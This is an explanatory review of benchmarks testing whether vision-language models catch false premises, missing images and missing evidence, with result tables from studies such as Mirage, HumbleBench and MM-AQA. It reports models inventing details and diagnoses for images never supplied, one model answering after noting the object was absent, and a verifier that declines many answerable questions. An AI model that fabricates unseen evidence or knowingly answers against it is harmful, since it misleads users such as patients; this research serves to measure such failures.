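| Model | Perceptual | Cognitive | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.7 | 61.6 | 77.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 60.1 | 67.1 | 82.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.8 | 65.7 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.7 | 71.2 | 84.3 |

All four models did best on the level that is supposed to be hardest. This may be because they didn't need the photograph. Anyone who knows what a kettle is can reject "the kettle, which is for toasting bread" without seeing the photograph. Running the questions without images would test this, but Li and colleagues do not report doing so.

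### Objecting without being asked

A user who mentions five mugs in passing is not asking the model to check the number. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ISEval, a test of how often models object on their own, based on math questions with pictures. GPT-4o rewrote the questions to introduce seven types of error, and people reviewed the results. There are 300 questions of each type, and each question comes in two versions, one with an added instruction to check the premises for errors and one without.

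The table shows how often models pointed out the error, averaged over the ten models that Yang and colleagues tested:

| Type of error | What is wrong with the question | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear citation | It doesn't say which object it means, such as which of two groups of balls someone removes. | 6.7% | 39.9% |
| Grammatical or wording error | The wording is garbled: a car "travels for 60 m and 2 hours." | 5.0% | 38.3% |
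| Misuse confusion | It uses the wrong term: a square has a "radius." | 6.1% | 41.7% |
| Irrelevant or incorrect condition | It includes a condition that has no bearing on the solution. | 3.0% | 32.5% |
| Lacking condition | It leaves out something needed for the solution. | 6.0% | 37.8% |
| Exclusive condition | It states two conditions that can't both hold. | 3.7% | 22.6% |
| Misguided logic | It suggests a wrong formula or a faulty step. | 25.0% | 61.9% |

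The instruction made a large difference to some models. GPT-4o went from 4.7% to 55.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate without the instruction, went from 22.0% to 57.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B improved much less, from 5.9% to 19.3%.

Not all of these errors are false premises in HaloQuest's sense. A question that leaves out a necessary figure is closer to insufficient context. Yang and colleagues also compare errors that can create a conflict between text and image with errors that can't. Without the instruction, every model pointed out fewer of the first kind, but most of the difference comes from misguided logic, which belongs to the second kind. When misguided logic is excluded, the average rate is about 5% for both kinds.

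Another limitation of ISEval is that every question contains an error, so a model that responded to the instruction by objecting to every question would get a perfect score. The improvement could therefore mean that models started checking the questions, or only that they became more likely to object.

*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests both whether models can pick the right answer about an image and whether they can reject all the answers offered when none is right. Its benchmark, HumbleBench, has 22,831 multiple-choice questions about objects, relations and attributes in photographs. The last of the five options is always "None of the above," which is correct for 14.6% of the questions. On those questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 52.4% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 51.8% and GPT-5 38.4%. A model that was good at picking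 the right answer wasn't always good at rejecting wrong ones. Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest accuracy of all 27 models when one of the other four options was correct, at 83.0%, but it chose "None of the above" only 34.6% of the time when that was correct.

For 20 open models, Tong and colleagues also added a prompt that encouraged caution. The models then chose "None of the above" in 37.4% of the cases where it was right, up from 25.7%. They also chose it in 11.2% of the cases where it was wrong, up from 5.2%. To see whether the models had become better at telling the cases apart, Tong and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

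d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is how often a model picks "None of the above" when that option is correct, and the false-alarm rate is how often it picks that option when it is incorrect. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, with 50% at zero. A model that simply picks "None of the above" more often raises both rates, so d′ stays roughly the same.

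For example, an open model called Cambrian has a higher hit rate than Gemini 3 Flash (65.3% against 51.8%). But its false-alarm rate is also higher (28.6% against 4.7%), so its d′ is about 1.0, while Gemini's is about 1.7. With the cautious prompt, d′ fell by more than 0.1 for ten of the 20 models and rose by that much for only two. The prompt mostly made models object more often, without making them better at distinguishing false premises from true ones. More frequent objections may also explain some of the gains in ISEval.

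Five people with university degrees also answered a sample of the questions. They chose "None of the above" 67.5% of the time when it was correct, compared with at most 52.5% for the models, although each person saw only eight such questions. On a larger set, where "None of the above" was always correct, people chose it 62.0% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the best open model, GLM-4.1V-Thinking.

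### True and false questions about one image

*KnowHal*, from August 2026, comes closer to a matched design. It has 1,800 images, each with four true-premise questions and four corresponding false-premise ones. The questions cover what something is, its attributes, its relation to other things, and facts about it from outside the picture.

Each true-premise question is paired with a false-premise one, so the difference between a model's two scores is the minimum share of pairs in which it got only the true-premise question right. A model that got 85% of the true-premise questions right and 37% of the false-premise ones would have done this in at least 48% of pairs.

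| Model | True-premise questions | False-premise questions | Pairs with only the true question right (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.6% | 49.3% | 37% |
| Doubao-Seed-2-Mini | 85.0% | 37.1% | 48% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 73.9% | 57.6% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 73.6% | 30.6% | 43% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 60.3% | 17.7% | 43% |

Doubao-Seed-2-Mini got 93.0% of the questions about what something is right when the premise was true, but only 27.1% when it was false. This is fairly good evidence that poor perception isn't the whole problem. It isn't conclusive, because a model can recognize a thing and still miss the detail that the false premise gets wrong.

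Questions involving outside knowledge were the hardest, and no model got more than 37.7% of the false ones right. In *KnowHal*'s example, stronger models sometimes applied facts about a real thing to a made-up one. At the reasoning level of Judge Before Answer, by contrast, general knowledge probably helped models reject the premise.

### Failing to see, failing to check, or going along

Suppose a model tells a user that the nonexistent toaster is silver. The three explanations make different predictions about what it would do in other situations:

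| Explanation | Asked directly, "Is there a toaster?" | Told to check the premise first |
|---|---|---|
| It failed to see | "Yes" | Still accepts the toaster |
| It failed to check | "No" | Corrects the user |
| It deferred to the user | "No" | Probably corrects the user, who has now invited it |

A direct question about the same image can therefore separate failing to see from the other two. In PVFH-Bench, Wang and colleagues did this with 258 photographs. For each one, a model named an object that was present and a similar-looking object that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. Wang and colleagues then asked four questions about each photograph. The averages cover ten models, five of which they also ran in a mode that reasons before answering:

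| Question | Right response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.4% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.8% |
| Where is [an unrelated absent object]? | Say it isn't there | 72.8% |
| Is the magazine in the upper or the lower half? | Say it isn't there | 43.5% |

Accuracy was 34 points lower on the fourth question than on the second, whereas it should have been about equally low on both if models simply mistook the newspaper for a magazine. In the reasoning mode, more than two thirds of the errors on the fourth question came from photographs where the same model had correctly answered that the object was absent when asked directly, so for most of these errors the model was able to detect the absence.

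The comparison is imperfect because a model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck, while the position question offers two answers that both presuppose the magazine. A more charitable explanation for the low score is that a user who asks about a magazine when only a newspaper is in view probably means the newspaper, so "the lower half" is a useful answer. Wang and colleagues think the similar object misleads the model, but it also gives the model something the user could plausibly have meant. When the absent object is unrelated to anything in the image, there is usually no such alternative, which might be part of why models rejected those questions more often.

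Ma and colleagues tested models with FPCO-Dialog, a set of conversations of ten questions, each about a single image. The first three questions describe something correctly, and the other seven repeat the same mistake, such as calling a train a bus. Qwen-VL-Max corrected the mistake 68.8% of the time, GPT-4o 48.2% and GPT-5 7.9%. On average, models corrected 56% of mistakes about what a thing was, 41% of those about an attribute and only 15% of those about location.

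Ma and colleagues do not count a missing correction as an error. When a user called a pickup truck a sedan and asked which way it was facing, GPT-5.4 answered "Toward the left" without correcting the user. Another model corrected the user first and then gave the same answer. The photograph supports that answer, so it isn't a hallucination, even if the user still thinks the truck is a sedan. The answer "silver" is different because the toaster it describes isn't in the image. Many of the swapped premises in Judge Before Answer are closer to the truck example. If a model says that the "five mugs" hang from hooks, it has missed the false premise, but the image still supports its answer.

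It is harder to tell whether a model failed to check the premise or deferred to the user, since an instruction to check would probably help with both. One option is to state the false information openly, as *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does by putting a false description of the scene before the question. A model that rejects "There is a toaster next to the kettle" but accepts "What color is the toaster?" is probably failing to check, because deference should make it at least as likely to accept the direct statement.

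Another option is to read the model's reasoning. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3.5-Plus had to say whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign. It wrote that there was no license plate, then "But I have to answer the question." It considered which nearby signs the user might have mistaken for a plate and replied that the license plate was to the right. Here the model had seen that the plate was missing and checked the question against the image, but answered anyway. In another example, it called the newspaper "a newspaper or a large magazine" and went straight on to its position, which looks more like a failure to check.

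Two examples aren't enough to show how common each pattern is, but reasoning clearly didn't solve the problem. Across the five models that Wang and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, accuracy on the fourth question was 60.9% without it and 40.2% with it. Deference can't easily explain the HumbleBench results, though, because the user offers "None of the above" as an answer, and even the strongest models missed it about half the time.

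## The Mirage study: answers about images that were never supplied

In nearly all the tests so far, the model had an image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study from March 2026, tests the extreme case of insufficient context, in which the model gets a question about an image but no image. In the kitchen example, this would happen if the upload failed and only the question about the mugs got through. The model should then point out that no image arrived and ask for it.

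When no image is supplied, models often describe one anyway. Asadi and colleagues call this the mirage effect, which they define as describing nonexistent visual input without expressing uncertainty or saying that the description is hypothetical.

### Phantom-0

To measure how often models answer questions about images they never received, the Mirage study introduced Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions. There are ten questions in each of 20 categories, which range from chest X-rays and brain scans to license plates, birds, circuit diagrams and paintings. Each model received only the question, with no image, no other instructions and no warning that anything was missing. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as what phase the moon is in, the researchers added "Answer based on the image."

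GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. It averaged over 60% across the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas license plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both cited textbook features of the tissue they named. Gemini 3 Pro identified a newspaper's language as Spanish under one setting and Chinese under another.

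Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a type of instruction common in evaluations, telling the model that it was a vision-language assistant and should base its statements on the visual evidence. Most models then had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. The instruction should have kept models closer to the evidence, but it also implied that an image had been supplied.

Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through their APIs, but this line largely removed the difference. An app that adds such a line automatically and then loses the image would therefore be especially likely to get a mirage.

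A mirage is therefore partly a false-premise error. The question "What is the license plate number shown?" presupposes a picture, and the line about attachments falsely states that there is one. The model can't have misread a hard-to-see detail, because there was no image, so it must have failed to check for one or gone along with the user.

The 60% figure depends on a fairly crude judge, GPT-5, which was given only the response. A refusal on safety grounds that didn't mention the image would count as a mirage, raising the rate, while a detailed description containing one "possibly" might not, lowering it. Rates for single categories are also imprecise, because each answer moves them by ten percentage points.

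### Invented diagnoses

In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. The supposed image was a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a skin mole or a pathology slide. They ran each of the five prompts 200 times, changing only the random seed.

The most common results included "normal" and no diagnosis, a category that combines responses noting the missing image, safety refusals and empty responses. But diseases together outnumbered both. The frequent ones included melanoma, carcinoma and a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

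The prompt's wording probably contributed to this, because people who ask for a "final diagnosis" usually have some reason to worry, and the prompt stated that an image was there. The test also covered only one model. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 answered a question about a nonexistent chest X-ray with a full radiology report that found nothing wrong. For a patient with pneumonia whose upload had failed, such a report could be more dangerous than a false alarm.

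### Later tests and newer models

A search found no rerun of Phantom-0 on newer models, but several other researchers have removed images from questions, and OpenAI does so when it tests its own models. The broadest recent results come from Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, who gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory data with and without the images. They counted a model as acknowledging the problem only if it cited the missing image and withheld a concrete answer. Five of the models illustrate the range:

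| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Acknowledged the missing image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.5% |

On average, the 28 models acknowledged that the image was missing 9.2% of the time. OpenAI's models have improved quickly, from 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 48.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, while Google's went from 1.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 5 never acknowledged a missing image, although safety filters blocked some of its responses, which therefore couldn't count as acknowledgments.

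We can't treat the other 91% of responses as mirages. Han and colleagues point out that they asked for an answer in their prompt, and that the text of a question sometimes contains useful clues. A response also counted as an answer if it included both a guess and a mention of the missing image.

Giving models an easy way to say that an image is missing helps some of them. In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from 950 multiple-choice questions about flaws in images and added the option "no image was provided." GPT-5.4 chose it every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 32.1% of the time and otherwise answered as if it had seen the picture.

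The type of question also matters. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations when there was no image, but only 21 of 700 questions about counting. Three other open models refused none of either kind. Gemma's results suggest that a model can notice a missing image with one type of question and miss it with another.

A test at Carnegie Mellon University found a much lower rate than Phantom-0 did. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented diagnoses in 18% of medical cases when the images were left out (Sapio, 2026, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*). But that figure covers only invented diagnoses, while Phantom-0's covers any confident response to a question about a missing image.

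Models can also answer questions about an image that was supplied but is useless. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave ten open models a black rectangle or the wrong picture, and the models produced mirages in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases before any extra training to decline. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) degraded medical images step by step and recorded whether a medical model, MedGemma, stopped answering by a point the study calls the breaking threshold. On one dataset of skin images, the model never stopped. On a dataset of retinal photographs, it still answered 16.0% of the time when the images were blurred and 64.8% when they were noisy, so it apparently recognized the loss of evidence much better with blur than with noise.

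### Why a model would answer

Asadi and colleagues suspect the cause lies in training. A model receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and developers hope it will learn to get the answer from the image. But if the question alone makes the answer fairly predictable, the model can do almost as well by ignoring the image.

Ahmed and colleagues put this mathematically. Training minimizes a loss, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts the answers. The best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model overall, and the difference is

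H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A when only the question Q is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty when the image V is also known. The difference between them, I(A; V | Q), is the information the image adds.

Suppose that bananas are yellow in 90% of the training photographs and green in the rest. Ignoring the image then adds only 0.47 bits to the model's loss per question about a banana's color. If every number of mugs from one to eight were equally common, ignoring the image would add 3 bits per question about how many mugs there are. Training would therefore push the model much harder to use the image for counting mugs than for naming a banana's color.

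According to Ahmed and colleagues, the training data also contain no examples with the image missing, so training never penalizes a model for answering without one. They suggest that the model then assumes the image that would most likely accompany the question. This could explain why the answers lean towards disease, because medical images tend to get into training data when they show something noteworthy. The formula for the loss is proven, but the idea that models fill in a likely image is an assumption.

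### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also tested how well models do on established benchmarks without the images. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

MMMU-Pro, for example, has 1,730 university-level questions with four options each. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of them (47.9%) correctly without the images and 76.0% correctly with the images. Its mirage score is 47.9 / 76.0, or 63%.

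It would be a mistake to conclude that 63% of GPT-5.1's performance comes from the text. Someone who picks options at random gets 25% of four-option questions right, so even a model that learned nothing from the text would have a mirage score of 25 / 76.0, or 33%. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives a fairer figure:

(47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 45%

The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, the only kind in the study's version of the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%.

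Four models tested on six benchmarks kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. The share kept ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical ones at the upper end. The study gives enough detail to adjust the results for chance in nine of the 24 model-benchmark combinations. According to the study, MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine more broadly) have five options per question, so chance accuracy is 20% on both.

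| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
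| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The adjustment lowers the average for these nine from 63% to 47%, which is still high for benchmarks that are supposed to require images. But the table contradicts one of the study's main claims, that in every combination the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that the images added. For that to be true, every mirage score would have to be above 50%, and Gemini 3 Pro's scores on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA are both below that.

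A model can also get a low mirage score because it is willing to decline questions. In tests by Han and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 37% and Gemini 4 Argon 57%. GPT-6 Astra declined to answer about half the questions because the image was missing, and each refusal counted as an error.

A high mirage score also doesn't show that a model had mirages. The prompts told models that they must select exactly one answer, which a model can do from the wording of the question without describing any picture. The mirage rate measures how a model behaves when an image is missing, while the mirage score mostly reflects how well a benchmark's questions can be answered from their text alone. *HumanVQA* (2026), for example, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 93.5% of questions correctly with images and 55.2% without them. The images clearly help this model a great deal, but its mirage score is still 59%.

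### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The clearest example of how well a model can do on a benchmark without seeing its images is what Asadi and colleagues call a "super-guesser." They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On a held-out test set, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

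This is strong evidence that the benchmark's questions contain clues to their answers. Asadi and colleagues think that some of these clues come from the language models that developers use to write such questions. But the result doesn't show that the text model knows more radiology than a radiologist, because the model had been trained on 100,000 questions in the same style and the radiologists presumably had not. It also doesn't show that the leading vision-language models rely on the same clues, since they did not have that training.

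An independent study of chest X-rays found a milder version of the effect. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma-27B-text, a medical model that receives only text, on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. The model scored 55.3%, higher than two of the study's five vision-language models and lower than the other three. Always answering "no" would have scored 52.0%.

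On one group of questions, the text-only model scored 91.8%, higher than every model that used the image. Every finding mentioned in that group was present in the X-ray, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. Across all the questions about whether a finding was present, the text-only model's balanced accuracy, which weights the "yes" and "no" cases equally, was 49.4%, no better than chance.

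### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that don't need an image, benchmark developers often remove the image and ask a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method (guess mode) with leaving the image out and not mentioning it (mirage mode). In guess mode, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks tested. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in mirage mode on 23, higher in guess mode on five and the same on two, which is too lopsided to be luck. Both modes gave the model the same information about the question, so being told that the image was missing should not have made it less accurate.

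Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model operates in two different ways. It relies on obvious clues when it guesses, but also picks up on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if an image exists. They also report that, in a related test, naming the benchmark in the prompt made Gemini 3 Pro more accurate without images, which suggests that it had learned something about the benchmark datasets in training.

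The drop may have more mundane explanations. The added sentence contradicted the prompt before it, which still told the model to answer based on the image. A model allowed to guess may also put less effort into its answer. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe the internal mechanism, and the comparison covers only one model. Under any of these explanations, asking a model to guess will fail to identify some of the questions it can answer without an image.

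### What B-Clean removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to make existing benchmarks a better test of vision. It runs every model under comparison without the images, removes each question that at least one of them answered correctly, and then tests the models with images on whatever is left. (An optional step also removes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer.)

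The Mirage study used GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro to filter three benchmarks, removing about three quarters of the questions from each. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240. With images supplied, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%. Accuracy changed much less on MMMU-Pro, where Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 68.0% to 68.2%.

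B-Clean also removes questions that need an image if a model guesses the answer correctly, so these numbers don't prove that most of the questions never needed one. Suppose every question in a benchmark needs the image and has four options, and three models guess independently. The chance that all three get a given question wrong is (3/4)³, or 42%, so B-Clean would remove the other 58%. With five options, it would remove 49%. Real models often make the same wrong guess, which lowers these figures. Still, luck could account for much of the 75.3% of MMMU-Pro and 77.0% of MicroVQA that B-Clean removed.

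Adding more models removes more questions through lucky guesses. Even so, when Ahmed and colleagues tested five models across ten kinds of image, only 46.1% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model without the image. The share evidently depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

The filter also biases the scores on the questions that remain. If a model reads the image correctly for half of a set of five-option questions and gives its usual guess for the rest, and a fifth of its guesses are right, it scores 50% + 10% = 60%. B-Clean removes every question for which the usual guess is right. The model's guesses on the remaining questions are therefore all wrong, and its score falls to 50%, although its ability to read images hasn't changed. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to a given question would score zero, which is worse than chance. GPT-5.1's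 15.4% on MicroVQA is slightly below the 20% expected from random guessing.

This bias is too small to explain the whole drop on MicroVQA. The remaining questions may also be harder than average, or more of them may have wrong answer keys, as *MMGist* found among questions that no model could answer.

Judging by the published numbers, B-Clean also appears to discard a lot of evidence of real vision. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions correctly without images and about 717 with them, a gain of about 382. Only 56 of its correct answers were among the 240 questions that B-Clean kept. The remaining gain of about 326 came from questions that B-Clean removed, mostly because another model had answered them correctly without the image.

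Asadi and colleagues caution that scores after filtering are only for comparing the models that took part. They emphasize that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. But both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, with gaps of 1.1 and 2.0 points after filtering, and Gemini 3 Pro came first throughout.

Lotfinia and colleagues argue that removing the image can't show whether a model's ordinary correct answers depend on the image, because a model may behave differently without one. Instead, they kept the question and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. If the first patient has fluid around the lungs and the second doesn't, a model that uses the image should change its answer.

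One model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. The three vision-language models that did use the image used it unreliably. They changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the finding was different in the new X-ray, and 22% to 26% when it was the same. A mirage score can't measure this kind of partial reliance.

### Is a mirage a hallucination?

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. In their view, a hallucinating model adds false details to a valid situation, such as a fork on a plate when the picture shows only the plate. A model that has a mirage gets the situation itself wrong, because it invents the input and bases everything else on it. They also point out that a mirage need not contain any error. If a model picks the right diagnosis for an X-ray it never received, neither its accuracy nor its reasoning will reveal the problem.

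The chance that a mirage is correct is a weak reason to put it in a separate category, though, because the carton of milk in the closed fridge may be real too. A mirage clearly counts as a hallucination under the *OmniHallu* definition, since no input supports a description of a missing photograph. It arguably counts even under the stricter definition by Liu and colleagues, because it usually includes a false claim. Nobody can check the license plate number, but Gemini 3 Pro often began such answers with "Based on the image provided," which was false because there was no image.

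It therefore seems better to treat a mirage as an extreme kind of hallucination, in which the context is missing entirely and the question falsely implies that it is there. The separate name is still useful because the extreme case is easier to catch. An app can check whether a file is attached before it passes on the question, without having to understand any pictures. That check can't reveal that a fridge door in a photo is shut, or that a model given a good photo answered without using it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the last case can't be observed from the output alone, so some researchers look for signs of it inside the model.

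## MM-AQA: images and texts that leave out part of the evidence

An intact image may still lack the evidence needed to answer a question. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built the MM-AQA benchmark by taking questions with known answers and removing or spoiling the evidence. They then recorded whether models still answered.

### What makes a question answerable

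Madhusudhan and colleagues write each test item as x = (I, q), where I is the evidence (images or document pages) and q is the question. Y is the set of possible answers. An item is answerable if the evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer y* in Y, and unanswerable if nobody could reliably determine such an answer from the evidence. A model f should then do the following:

f(x) = y* if x is answerable

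f(x) = ABSTAIN if x is unanswerable

This definition is broader than HaloQuest's category of insufficient context. Like the milk question, the toaster question is unanswerable, because a toaster that isn't there has no correct color. A question with two equally good answers is also unanswerable. MM-AQA accepts "I don't know" in all of these cases.

### Gaps in the image and gaps in the text

MM-AQA has 2,079 questions. Of these, 553 come from MMMU, the university-level exam questions with figures, and the other 1,526 from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents. The MMMU part has 300 answerable questions from ten subjects, mostly in science and engineering, and 253 unanswerable versions.

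A language model first judged how much each MMMU question depended on its image. If the answer required the image, a program edited the image and left the question unchanged. The program either cut away half of the picture, covered at least 70% of it with 20 scattered black rectangles, blurred it, darkened it to a fifteenth of its brightness, or laid nine black bars across it. One biology question shows a section through a left leg and asks the model to identify structure 170. In the unanswerable version, black rectangles hide the parts of the drawing needed to answer.

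When the image mattered less, a language model rewrote the question and left the image unchanged. One math problem describes a 25-foot ladder whose top slides down a wall at 1 foot per second, and asks how fast the bottom is moving when it is 7 feet from the wall. A student can solve this without the picture. In the rewritten version, the ladder also gets longer, and the text gives the sliding speed only for a period that starts two seconds after that moment. The context is missing from the text, and studying the picture more closely wouldn't help.

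The program altered the document questions in similar ways. It hid or cropped the pages that contained the answer, or erased and changed numbers in tables. Sometimes it changed the question instead, for example by replacing 2015 with 2031 in a question about Netflix's operating leases.

Some of these edits don't clearly make a question unanswerable. If the program changes a number in a table and the model reports the new number, the evidence it received supports its answer, but MM-AQA counts the answer as a failure. The program also erased random words from these pages, which makes some of the damage visible. Other edits add a note that contradicts the document. One question asks for the color of a component in a figure, and the added note says that a later revision of the document shades it grey. The original figure is still there, so naming the color it shows seems defensible. VTK-Bench,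 which also pairs images with text that contradicts them, counts answers that follow the image as correct.

Two vision-language models checked the edited questions. A question stayed in if both models judged it unanswerable, and people reviewed the disagreements. Three annotators later confirmed 98% of a sample of the accepted questions.

### How often the models declined

Each response falls into one of five groups. The table shows how many of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to the MMMU questions fell into each group under three conditions. The counts are estimates from published percentages and could be off by one or two.

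| Response | Symbol | Alone, ordinary prompt | Alone, strong instruction | With a verifier, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer to an answerable question | TP | 182 | 179 | 115 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | FP | 118 | 107 | 35 |
| Declined an answerable question | FN | 0 | 14 | 150 |
| Declined an unanswerable question | TN | 3 | 105 | 210 |
| Answered an unanswerable question | AU | 250 | 148 | 43 |

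Madhusudhan and colleagues describe FN in words as declining an unanswerable question, but their formulas only work if FN means declining an answerable one, as in the table. The three main measures are

accuracy on answerable questions = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

accuracy on unanswerable questions = TN / (TN + AU)

abstention rate = (FN + TN) / all questions

The next table gives the first two measures for the MMMU part:

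| System | Answerable, ordinary prompt | Unanswerable, ordinary prompt | Answerable, strong instruction | Unanswerable, strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 1.2% | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 | 68.3% | 4.9% | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% | 4.0% | 47.3% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a verifier | 38.2% | 82.9% | 36.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5 with a verifier | 53.6% | 61.7% | 57.1% | 64.0% |

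The ordinary prompt told models to answer the question carefully and didn't mention declining. Most models will follow a format that calls for a final answer, so the very low rates in the second column partly reflect the prompt and don't show that the models were unable to recognize the gaps. Madhusudhan and colleagues had already asked two models from the same families as those tested to check these questions, and the two models judged most of them unanswerable.

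The strong instruction warned that any wrong answer could have "extreme negative impacts" and that the user would go to prison for building a bad system. It also told the model to say "I Don't Know" if it was unsure. Since it combined a threat with permission to decline, we can't tell which made the difference. A plainer prompt did better on the MMMU questions. When Madhusudhan and colleagues told Claude to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer, it declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right. This suggests that many of its earlier errors came from not checking. The same prompt worked less well on documents, where Claude declined 82.8% of the unanswerable questions but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 67.3% to 46.4%.

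The verifier is a second copy of the model that receives the question, the evidence and the first copy's answer. It either approves the answer or replaces it with "I don't know." Its instructions treat a wrong approval as worse than abstaining, which may be why it blocked many good answers. With the verifier, Claude declined to answer about half of the answerable questions.

The drop in accuracy from 60.7% to 38.2% overstates the harm the verifier did, because accuracy counts a declined question the same as a wrong answer. If Claude's first answers were as good as when it worked alone, the verifier blocked about 83 of 118 wrong answers (70%) and 67 of 182 right ones (37%). If a right answer to an answerable question earned one point, any wrong or unsupported answer lost one and declining scored zero, as in the scoring Kalai and colleagues recommend, Claude would score −186 alone, −76 with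 the strong instruction and +37 with the verifier. Someone who needs as many answers as possible might still prefer Claude without a verifier.

### Which gaps were easiest to notice

Madhusudhan and colleagues also broke the results down by type of edit. All the figures in this table come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone, with the strong instruction and step-by-step reasoning:

| Source | What changed | Unanswerable questions | Declined |
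|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | The question asks for something the image can't provide | 65 | 78.5% |
| MMMU | The question is ambiguous or contradictory | 48 | 45.8% |
| MMMU | Blur, darkness or bars obscure the image | 60 | 43.3% |
| MMMU | Masks or cropping remove part of the image | 80 | 26.2% |
| Documents | Pages or figures are missing | 354 | 86.4% |
| Documents | Numbers or table columns are corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
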